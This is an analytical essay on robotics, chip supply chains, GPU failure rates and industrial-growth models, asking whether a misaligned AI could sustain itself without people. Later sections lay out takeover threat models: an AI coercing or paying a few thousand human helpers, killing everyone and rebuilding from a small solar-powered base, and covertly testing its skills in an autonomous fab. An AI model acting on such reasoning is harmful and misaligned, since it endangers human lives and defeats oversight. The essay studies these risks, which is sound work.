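Robots that dance or do backflips usually learned the movements in simulation. Thousands of virtual copies try different movements, and the training program reinforces those that keep the robot balanced and on course. Engineers vary the friction, weight and motor strength between copies so that the controller will work on a real robot. This works well for walking because the physics is fairly simple. Simulating fingers that squeeze a wet cloth or push a cable into a socket is much harder.

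Developers rely heavily on imitation learning to teach robots to handle objects. A person controls the robot from a distance (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's commands. The developers then train a model to predict what the person would do next.

A vision-language-action model is trained this way but also takes a written instruction. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, which can already tell a mug from a bowl, and then train it on robot recordings. Given "put the mug in the sink" and a view from the cameras, the model outputs about a second of motor commands, then takes in new images and repeats. According to Counterpoint Research, makers are now adding world models, which predict how a scene will change as the robot acts.

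Imitation has a weakness that shows up in long jobs. Once the gripper drifts a few centimetres from where any demonstrator held it, the model has no example to follow, and its next movement is likely to be worse. Suppose a job has n steps, and the robot completes each one with probability p whatever happened before:

chance of finishing the job = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. If it succeeded at each step 99.9% of the time, it would finish the job 98% of the time. A robot therefore has to be very reliable at each step before anyone can leave it alone with a whole task.

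Sales figures and videos don't show how much a robot can do on its own, because people can take over when the software fails. 1X planned for its staff to operate its home robot remotely during chores the robot had not learned, and a photograph in Global Times shows a student using a remote control to make a Unitree G1 grasp an object at a contest in Hangzhou in October 2026.

Robot training data is scarce because people have to produce it with real machines. Epoch AI found that the largest models for manipulating objects were trained with only about 1% as much computing power as leading AI models in other fields, and concluded that data rather than computing power was the main limit. Coefficient Giving, which cites the finding, adds that this could change quickly as more robots go to work and simulations improve.

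More data centres will not remove that limit directly. Chatbot developers could train on the enormous store of text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of recordings of hands at work. Better simulation could turn computing power into training data, which would make the hyperscalers' chips matter much more. Until then, companies have to build or buy robots to collect data, as Tesla plans to do.

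### Results in homes and factories

In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence ran one of the best-known tests of robots in unfamiliar places. It trained a vision-language-action model partly on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in around 100 homes. The robots then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they made frequent mistakes. In a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household chores, the winning team scored 26% on a measure that gave credit for partly finished work.

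Robots improve a lot with practice on a particular job. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported on a later model that also learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. This extra training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The robots were arms at a workstation, not humanoids, and the company was testing its own product.

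Figure has published unusually detailed results from a BMW plant in South Carolina, where its robots spent 11 months placing sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture. The company reported that they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts for 30,000 cars. The job required over 99% of placements to succeed and a full cycle of 84 seconds. The reported totals work out to about 150 seconds per car, although stoppages elsewhere on the line may explain much of the difference. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, was one of the parts that failed most.

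UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain jobs, such as stacking boxes. If the robot could work at that rate for 20 hours a day, it would do as much as a person does in 6 to 10 hours, or about one shift, so its low speed would not stop a factory from using it.

Makers seldom publish the average number of hours between failures, one of the figures buyers need most, but it can be roughly estimated from a success rate. A robot that handles an object every 10 seconds makes 360 attempts an hour. With a success rate of 99%, it would fail three or four times an hour. With 99.99%, it would average about 28 hours between failures, not counting mechanical breakdowns. Galbot's pharmacies may be a harder test than a laboratory because, according to ITHome, constant operation and changing stock expose faults that laboratory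 tests miss.

### The dispute over hands and control software

Cotra and Lee disagree about what mainly limits robots. Cotra thinks it is probably control software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, companies could already own many usable robot bodies when the software is ready. Lee thinks today's bodies are still far from good enough.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes the fuller case for Cotra's side. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since operated machines remotely to build underwater structures and perform surgery. A machine can therefore do skilled physical work if its controller is good enough. Binder also notes that amputees farm and weld with split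 hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate a robot, and that companies could mount tools directly on the robot's arm instead of making it grip them.

The evidence from teleoperation has limits. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where people couldn't be present. Skilled staff also clean and maintain surgical robots, so the success of these robots is weak evidence of what a machine can do cheaply for years. A person using a cable-operated prosthetic hook feels some of the force through the cable and harness, which is more feedback than many robot grippers provide.

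Lee notes that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move in many ways, while a robot can easily crush what it picks up. He puts at least as much weight on energy use, durability and the cost of repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and a cut finger heals. Lee also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper for most jobs, with a person doing the small part that the machines can't.

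Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has a different objection to the software view. The skin of the human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, and current robots have nothing comparable for recording touch. Training a model on video therefore leaves out much of the information people use when they handle things. If he is right, the shortage of data is partly a hardware problem that more video won't solve. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion between Cotra and Lee, mentioned one reply, that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars use lidar and radar.

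Brooks also warns that full-sized walking robots store a lot of energy to stay upright and can injure people when they fall. This danger gives factories a reason to keep the robots away from workers, but it would matter much less at a site with no people.

Musk has robots to sell, which gives him a reason to play down their problems, but his account supports parts of both positions. According to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* (2026), he said in October 2026 that hands, mechanical reliability and AI all needed more work, and that Tesla shouldn't sell a robot that broke after a few weeks. He also told the group Tesla Owners Silicon Valley in an interview that it was hard to find flexible touch sensors that would not break "after a few thousand cycles", according to Teslarati. A hand that grips something every 10 seconds would reach 3,000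 cycles in a little over eight hours. AgiBot now advertises a hand with touch sensing over its whole surface, and its spin-off AgiLink has made over 15,000 hands of various kinds. This shows that suppliers can make complex hands in quantity, but not how long the hands last.

Lee and Binder are closer on dexterity than they first appear. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with, say, bigger knobs, and Binder similarly proposes redesigning tools for robots. Their harder disagreement is about durability and repair costs, on which Binder offers much less evidence. His comparison with cars is useful for the cost of making a robot but less useful for durability, because a car doesn't flex dozens of small joints thousands of times a day.

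### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test would be to have a skilled remote operator and an AI do the same jobs with the same robot. If the operator worked almost as well as a person using their own hands and the AI did much worse, software would be the main problem. If both did badly, the main problem would be the robot's body. The operator would need good touch feedback and a fast connection, since otherwise failures caused by a poor control system would be mistaken for limits of the robot's hands.

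Repair records from large fleets at work would be useful evidence of durability, including hours between failures and the cost of parts and labour per hour worked. The robots at Chimelong could provide some of this data, though greeting visitors strains a robot's hands much less than changing pumps does.

Cotra and Lee each named developments that would change their minds. Cotra said she would want to know how fast robot hands are improving and whether a company with $100 million could build an excellent one now. If general-purpose robot control made no progress for a couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have risen rapidly in 2026, but Lee also wanted to see lower repair costs and more capable robots, and most buyers still want robots for shows or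 research.

If robots' bodies are the problem, people would get more warning, because new factories for hands, motors and spare parts would have to appear before robots could replace many workers. If software is the problem, an update could make robots that companies already own much more useful within weeks. The effect would be smaller than one would expect from shipment totals, because much of today's stock is small machines like the G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall and can lift only two or three kilograms with each arm. A technician replacing a server often has to lift ten times that.

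## Chips, spare parts and the people still needed

Even excellent robots could not keep an AI running forever, because chips fail and making new ones requires a long chain of factories. The third premise holds only if ordinary investment automates that chain too.

### From quartz to a server

An AI chip begins as quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Furnaces remove the oxygen, and chemical plants purify the silicon until impurities make up less than one part in a billion. Workers melt the silicon in a crucible, pull out a single large crystal and saw it into wafers, thin discs 30 centimetres across. The crucible must be made of exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

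A chip plant, or fab, then builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. A lithography machine projects each pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch material away or add more. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. A wafer spends about three months in the fab. A packaging plant mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from other fabs. A server maker then adds power supplies, network cards and cooling.

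| Stage | Main firms | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Very pure quartz | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | drive mining machines, run purification plants |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | set up furnaces, inspect crystals, repair saws and polishers |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | build the machines, install them in fabs, service them |
| AI processors | TSMC | trace defects, adjust processes, maintain machines |
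| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | the same, and solve problems with stacking |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | set up new products, inspect, repair |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | fit boards, cables and coolant hoses, test |

The table leaves out hundreds of suppliers of chemicals, gases, valves and pumps. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay about transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), stresses that each step depends on a few important companies and that the steps happen in different parts of the world. An AI that controlled TSMC's fabs would still need spare parts from ASML in the Netherlands.

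### How far a fab runs itself

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes almost all the leading AI processors. People rarely carry wafers in its factories, because overhead rails move the wafers in sealed boxes and software chooses the next machine for each box. TSMC's *Intelligent Operations* describes how the company has extended this transport system to connect several large factories and added mobile robots. Machine-learning programs also look for defects and for signs that equipment is about to fail.

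Even so, TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, according to its annual report. Almost half were professionals, mainly engineers, and 24,917 were technicians. Much of their work starts when something goes wrong. When a machine begins to ruin wafers, for example, an engineer has to find out why, and a technician has to open it, clean it and replace the worn part.

TSMC's sales rose 32% in 2025, measured in Taiwan dollars, while its number of technicians rose only 2%. Sales overstate the growth in physical output because newer chips sell for more, but TSMC still seems to need less routine labour per wafer than it used to. It also employed 10% more professionals. Automation was therefore slowing the growth of the workforce without shrinking it, and TSMC (2026) was still advertising for fab technicians in March.

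### Whether new investment replaces people

Most of the money is going into more capacity. TSMC expects to make $60–64 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, and to spend more over 2026–2028 than it did in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts its spending by the end of September at $40.6 billion. In May, Brown's *TSMC Symposium* (2026) reported that 18 new fabs and packaging plants were under construction or had recently broken ground.

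New plants need new staff. Packaging has become a bottleneck for AI chips, and TSMC plans to build a site in Kaohsiung with a training base for packaging engineers, according to bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, worries that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave the industry short of engineers and technicians, Focus Taiwan reported.

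The memory makers have announced bolder plans for automation. SK hynix wants to have an "autonomous fab" by 2030. The plan combines AI that makes operating decisions, robots, and a "digital twin", a detailed computer model on which engineers can test changes before making them in the real plant (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*). The company also approved two new fabs in August 2026, at a cost of about $38 billion (SiliconANGLE, *SK hynix approves $38B+ investment in two new memory fabs*, 2026). But Doh Seung-yong, its head of digital transformation, said new fabs take too long to build and ramp up, so the company must also get more out of the ones it has (The Korea Times, *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030*, 2026).

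Samsung (2026) has the same target date, 2030, for making all its factories "AI-driven", including those that don't make chips. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026) adds that the company will introduce humanoid robots in phases. These are mostly still plans. SK hynix's fabs had a digital twin by June 2026, but Buntz's *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* (2026) reported that commercial use would follow in stages. "Autonomous" may also mean only that software schedules the work and diagnoses faults, while people still repair the machines.

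The commercial reason to automate is much stronger in a fab than in a data centre, although wages have little to do with it. Based on the average in TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*, pay and benefits for TSMC's 90,557 employees come to about $12.3 billion a year. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, TSMC takes in that much in less than four weeks. If automation let the same fabs produce and sell 10% more chips, the extra sales would be worth almost $19 billion a year, or about $12 billion after production costs at TSMC's current gross margin. That is about as much as TSMC would save by eliminating its entire payroll.

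That answers a doubt Lee raised in his Asterisk conversation with Cotra. When the moderator, Clara Collier, suggested that running TSMC's fabs autonomously would be a huge gain, Lee doubted it would be hugely profitable unless the fabs ran dramatically faster without people. But while customers want more chips than TSMC can make, even a modest gain in output would be very profitable. This reasoning applies best to bottlenecks. A quartz mine that already meets demand gains little by producing more, so automating it would mainly save its owner wages.

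### How fast an isolated data centre decays

Suppose a data centre still had power and cooling but could get no new chips. If a constant share of its chips failed each year and nobody repaired them, the share still working would be:

share working = (1 − annual failure rate)^years

Operators publish more about interruptions than about permanent chip failures, so any rate used in this formula is approximate. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 graphics chips (GPUs) in Titan, an American supercomputer that has since closed. The first failure was a loss of contact with the rest of the computer for 1,127 chips and a serious memory error for 3,093, which together make up 22% of the total. The data covers more than six years, according to *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), so the rate is roughly 4% a year.

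*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that ran for up to 56.6 hours between failures. That works out to 155 failures a year, or about 5% per chip. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports a much higher hardware failure rate in IBM's AI systems, 2–5% a month, and says the vendor had to repair many of the faults. IBM's figure probably counts whole servers, each of which holds several chips.

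| Basis for the estimate | Annual failure rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, first failures | 4% | 96% | 88% | 82% |
| 3,000-GPU cluster | 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| IBM, 2% a month | 22% | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| IBM, 5% a month | 46% | 54% | 16% | 5% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows depends largely on repair. One broken power supply or leaking hose can stop a server full of working chips. Robots that could swap parts between dead servers might keep losses near the top rows, but if no one can do that, the bottom rows are more realistic. Some faults don't require physical repair. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 46% of repair tickets concerned software, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026). A capable AI could deal with many of those itself.

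A constant failure rate probably understates how often old equipment fails. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) finds that hard drives wear out faster as they age. In its model, doubling a drive's age nearly quadruples the expected number of wear-out failures to date. Chips have no moving parts, but their fans, pumps and connectors also age. But an AI that could not replace its chips would have good reason to run them slowly and keep them cool.

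Companies usually retire chips long before they break. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that performance on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a new chip does this arithmetic about 11 times as fast as one made five years earlier, so the old chip may not be worth its electricity and space even if it still works perfectly.

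Depreciation in company accounts depends on how long the owner expects to use a machine, and owners revise that estimate. In 2022 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its cloud servers from four years to six, according to a report cited in *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026). That would cut the yearly charge for a new server by a third. Fabs also keep making chips after their owners have written off the cost of the machines, which is why SemiWiki expects TSMC's profit margins to rise as its 3-nanometre production passes the five-year mark.

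At these rates, chip workers' leverage would take effect slowly. If TSMC's technicians all stopped work, AI computing would stop growing within months, but chips already in data centres could keep running for years. Even a small stock of spares would extend that time. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates that large AI systems need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. If 5% of chips failed each year, a 20% reserve of unused chips could replace them for about four years. By contrast, cutting the power or closing a gas valve would stop the chips within hours or days.

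### How many people today's AI needs

In the Asterisk conversation, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, though neither had a count to support the figure. Cotra wants researchers to make one by mapping the whole production chain, recording what people and machines do at each step, and asking how many people could die without affecting the AIs. She would then track how the number of people needed shrinks.

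If 20 companies in the chip chain each employed as many people as TSMC, the total would still be under 2 million, far short of tens of millions. Most of the rest would have to work in power generation, mining, transport and construction, or for suppliers to those industries. They are hard to count because most of their work serves other customers. If AI uses 1% of a copper mine's output, it may be responsible for 1% of the miners' work, but the mine would not run with only 1% of its miners.

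Cotra thinks it matters whether an AI would need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because the number affects how it could get their help. Tens of millions of people would be hard to coerce and harder to fool. A few thousand might include enough willing helpers, and the AI could threaten or pay the others. She therefore thinks that weaker milestones than full self-sufficiency will matter more for policy.

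She asked Lee whether an AI population could soon get by with about a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces and doing what the AI told them. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is spread around the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine. He did think an AI could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he hoped people would refuse.

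They disagreed much more about full self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, and in Planned Obsolescence she wrote that it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast on how slowly machines spread after they first work. About six years before the conversation, he saw delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon, even though he can't name a technical breakthrough it lacked. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

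Cotra expects companies to automate software work and physical work at the same time while AI becomes much more intelligent. She also allows for a route that barely involves humanoids, in which very capable AIs direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably find something like this, but he thinks it could take decades. Their forecasts therefore differ partly because they disagree about how fast AI could invent new technology, which data on robots or fabs cannot settle.

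### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

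TSMC's practices partly support him. Its approach to training assumes that 70% of learning comes from experience. According to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, TSMC is discussing a Texas fab with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip project, and Wei insists that TSMC run any such plant itself. That condition makes sense if a rich partner cannot make chips just by buying the machines and following a manual, though TSMC could have other reasons for wanting control.

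However, much of the knowledge is recorded. TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company uses software to turn their experience into standard procedures. It has also moved its know-how abroad. Its first Arizona fab began mass production in 2024, but with help from experienced staff from Taiwan, who would not be available in Lee's thought experiment.

Cotra replied to Lee that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable, so the knowledge won't exist only in people's heads by the time a misaligned AI needs it. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agreed that companies would push to automate these jobs.

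The first reply looks strong for the leading fabs. A fab generates a huge number of measurements, and SK hynix's plan depends on software that learns from its plants. The reply is weaker for small suppliers. Collier asked about parts of the chain where nobody has much reason to train an AI for one obscure process. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn such jobs as part of a broad range of physical work. Her answer therefore depends on the kind of robot that has made the least progress in real workplaces.

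Trial and error in chipmaking is also slow. A wafer takes about three months to finish, so an AI that had to see the final chip before trying again would get about four attempts a year. But it could run many experiments in parallel and measure wafers along the way, as engineers do now. An AI that had worked alongside people for years would need far fewer attempts than one that started after they had gone.

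### The last 1% of each job

Lee's other main argument is that machines will do 95% to 99% of many jobs and companies will hire people for the rest. Suppose 30 million people sustain AI today and machines take over 99% of the work in every job. If output stayed the same, the remaining work would fill 300,000 full-time jobs. If the industry then grew a hundredfold, it would need 30 million people again. Lee expects companies to expand production in this way.

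The remaining work also won't divide neatly into full-time jobs. A mine may need a person for only one hour a week, but if nobody knows which hour, someone has to live nearby. So the number of people needed could stay well above 300,000 even without growth.

Lee's example of self-driving cars partly supports each side. He recalled that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take. Yet Waymo got its cars to drive without anyone at the wheel, as Cotra would expect once companies put enough money and training into a valuable task. People still do other jobs around the cars, such as repairs. Companies may therefore take a decade to automate the last 1% of a task when that is profitable, and still leave people the odd jobs around it that are not profitable to automate.

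Some of those jobs might also disappear because an AI that wanted only computing could make a few kinds of chip and stop producing everything else. TSMC says it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, using 305 technologies. Today's workforce is therefore a poor guide to the smallest one such an AI would need.

### Starting again from a small base

Some people who worry about AI takeover think an AI could kill everyone without first controlling the whole supply chain. In their view, it would need only a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen capable robots. It could rebuild the rest later, using all the chips, spare parts and machines that people left behind.

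One version of the argument starts even smaller, with an AI as capable as a brilliant person that has only one chip to run on, a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. Solar panels can last 25 to 30 years. If 5% of chips failed each year, about half would still work after 13 years, and an AI could take very good care of them.

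A modest base would need a manageable amount of power. Based on the figures for Abilene, 1,000 Blackwell chips and their cooling need about 3 megawatts. In a reasonably sunny place, supplying that with solar power would take roughly 13 megawatts of panels, covering about 25 hectares, plus batteries for the night. Many companies already own solar farms of that size. The chips could run about 2,500 AI workers if each needed one H100's worth of computing, or 250 if each needed ten.

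Critics reply that such a remnant could not sustain itself, because the grid would fail within days or weeks and robots would break down without the factories that supply their motors, bearings and batteries. They add that with little computing power and no trade, rebuilding might take centuries. Losing the grid would stop an AI that relied on it, but would matter much less to one with its own solar panels. Keeping the robots working would be harder. Two robots could repair each other only while they had working parts, and today's humanoids wear out quickly. A warehouse full of new robots would give the AI more time, but it would still have to learn to make hands and motors before the supply ran out.

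People who favour the smaller base also argue that a chip industry could be much simpler than today's, which is designed to make chips cheaply in huge numbers. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns than EUV machines and are easier to build, but one may take days to pattern a wafer, while an EUV machine patterns more than a hundred an hour. An AI in no hurry could use warehouses full of them. That might remove the need for ASML's EUV machines, but the AI would still have to produce pure silicon, light-sensitive coatings, gases and the machines for etching and adding material. Nobody has shown that all of these can be simplified together.

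The smaller base therefore seems physically possible for an AI that prepared well, but relying on it would be very risky. AI Impacts, which published the essay on transformative AI, argues that an AI could be confident of rebuilding its supply chain only if it had tested every skill beforehand, and that killing everyone without such tests would put its own future at unacceptable risk. Tests on that scale would normally be a warning sign, but if SK hynix gets its autonomous fab, the company will run some of them itself for commercial reasons. An AI working there could then learn, without showing hostile intent, which jobs it still couldn't do.

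A small base would also have to survive the takeover, and people who were still alive could destroy a 25-hectare solar farm in an afternoon. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues instead that the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to about the scale of the world economy, with secret data centres able to withstand retaliation. That is far more than an AI would need to survive once there were no people left to attack it.

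## How fast investors could automate physical production

So far companies have built data centres quickly, power plants more slowly and useful robots hardly at all. People who say we are building what a misaligned AI would need can accept this and still argue that once AI can do physical work, robots and automated factories will be so profitable that investors will pay for everything still missing. Their argument then depends on how long investors would take.

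An industrial explosion is growth in which automated factories build more automated factories, so that a shortage of workers no longer limits production. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how fast this could happen in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, and Damon Binder published a more detailed estimate in August 2026. Both conclude that an automated economy, or its stock of robots, could double about once a year.

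Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of their two methods, and Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's work. Davidson and Hadshar also call their paper a rough research note. Binder warns that he wrote the appendices to his technical write-up, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (May 2026), with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text.

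### AI-directed human labour

Davidson and Hadshar expect the explosion to begin before the robots are ready. In their opening stage, AI-directed human labour, manual workers wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI watches them work, tells each one how to improve, and coordinates large projects as conditions change. This requires no progress in robotics, so a company could adopt it soon after AI became good enough at planning and giving advice.

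They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, and a forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this might take only a few years. The estimate multiplies three gains:

- Better workers, 2×. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run firms, 3×. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
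- More manual workers, 2×, as people whose office jobs have gone take up physical work.

The product is 12, which they round down to about 10. This is probably too high, mainly because it includes a threefold gain from better management. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites official American data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. He thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. That would raise an average plant's output by less than 20%. Better instructions also wouldn't let workers pour ten times as much steel from the same furnaces.

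Even a much smaller gain would give companies a reason to have AI direct physical work that people still did, as happens in the special economic zones of AI 2027. People could still stop work, but they might know less about what the whole operation was for.

In the next stage, robots gradually take over physical tasks until people have no advantage in any of them. A large set of factories could then reproduce as a whole by making the parts for the machines that make the parts, though no single robot would copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar note that small organisms multiply faster than large ones and that fruit-fly populations can double in days, so they think machines might eventually do the same. Epoch AI considers such biological comparisons weak evidence on their own, because nobody knows whether they apply to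 AI-built machines.

### Two ways to estimate the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar start by estimating how long today's factories take to produce their own value. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value had been new factories and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1). Their note gives both totals in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio, but they must be trillions. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which also uses US Bureau of Economic Analysis accounts, puts all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion. A total of $5.4 billion would be only a five-thousandth of that, which is too little for all of manufacturing.

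They then adjust the two-year estimate. It is slightly too short because complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also leaves out the cost of labour, very roughly half of the total, but they expect robots to cost less than people and think that running factories day and night would more than compensate. Finally, they assume that highly capable AI managers could make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Dividing 2.1 years by two to four gives about 6 to 12 months, which they report as "roughly 1 year or less". Most of the reduction comes from this assumed management gain, for which their figures are much higher than Binder's.

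The calculation also leaves out wear, which lengthens the doubling time, and compound growth, which shortens it. If 8% of the equipment wore out each year and factories continuously reinvested everything else, the stock would double in about 1.7 years, not counting any gain from better management. Leaving out the mines and power stations that supply the factories is more serious, because power generation needs a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

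Their other estimate compares what a humanoid robot could earn with what it costs. Binder does a similar calculation and gets a much shorter payback time (the time a machine takes to earn back its price).

| | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one robot | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Value of its work in a year | $40,000 wage × 3 for working day and night × 2 for above-average work = $240,000 | $30 an hour × 8,760 hours = $262,800 |
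| Payback time | 0.42 years, or 5 months | 0.11 years, or 6 weeks |

The two robots earn nearly the same, because Binder assumes a higher wage but does not assume that the robot works better than a person. Nearly all the difference therefore comes from the robot's price. Davidson and Hadshar chose a round figure within the $30,000–150,000 range that robots cost in 2025, while Binder used what he expects a robot to cost once factories make as many robots as cars.

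Neither figure is a doubling time, because the price of a robot covers only a small share of the factory that made it. Suppose the factory's owner spreads the cost of its equipment over ten years, and this accounts for $20,000 of a $100,000 robot. For robots to double in one year, their earnings have to cover a new factory within that year, so the $20,000 becomes $200,000. Adding the other $80,000 brings the total to $280,000, which is slightly more than the robot earns in a year, so it breaks even after about 13 months.

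Davidson and Hadshar also point out that doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of one to two years. Because of these two problems, they lengthen their estimate from five months to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less by assuming that human thinking makes up perhaps half of the cost of building a robot and that AI would supply that thinking cheaply. They put less weight on this method than on the factory ratio. Their overall estimate of the initial doubling time is on the order of a year in the main text but a few years in the appendix. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

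A six-week payback would also not last, because the first robots would compete with people paid $30 an hour, but later ones would compete with other robots. Binder calculates elsewhere that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage. If competition lowered the price of an hour's work to that level, or $2.40, a $30,000 robot would take about 17 months to pay for itself. Many companies would still consider that a good investment.

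Binder's calculation covers the robot's body but not the chips that control it. For the chips, he assumes that matching a human brain takes a quadrillion operations a second, the central figure in a 2020 estimate by Joe Carlsmith. A $425,000 share of a data centre could then replace about 130 workers. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If matching a brain took a hundred times more computing than Binder assumes, the same equipment would replace only one or two workers and take more than five years to pay for itself. Binder expects any such problem to go away as computing gets cheaper.

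### Binder's model of a self-reproducing economy

Binder's main model replaces the single ratio for manufacturing with a record of what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed such records, called input-output tables, in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

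Let x be a list of each industry's yearly output. A holds the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacement of its worn-out capital, and B the capital it requires. If the economy reinvests everything, its growth rate g solves:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

I is the identity matrix, so Ix is total output. The left side is the output that remains after the economy has supplied its own inputs and replaced worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital that every industry needs to grow at rate g.

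A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works.

| Per $1 of yearly output | Machine makers | Power stations |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used up (A) | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines worn out each year (D) | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Machines required (B) | $1 | $2 |

Suppose this economy makes $100 of machines and $50 of electricity a year. The machine makers use $40 of the electricity and the power stations use the other $10. Together the industries own $200 of machines, of which $20 wear out each year. That leaves $80 of new machines to add to the $200, so the economy grows by 40% a year. Both industries can grow at that rate indefinitely, because the ratio between them stays the same. Economists call this balanced growth. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.7 years.

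Binder solves the same equation for 398 industries. (His August article gives 402, the number in the government's 2017 tables, but four don't fit the model.) He then adds industries for robots and computing, which replace all human labour. Each existing industry buys robots and computing in proportion to the wages it used to pay. The table gives his doubling times in years, and each row adds a cost to those already included in the rows above.

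| What the model includes | Today's operating hours | Day and night, with maintenance stops | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
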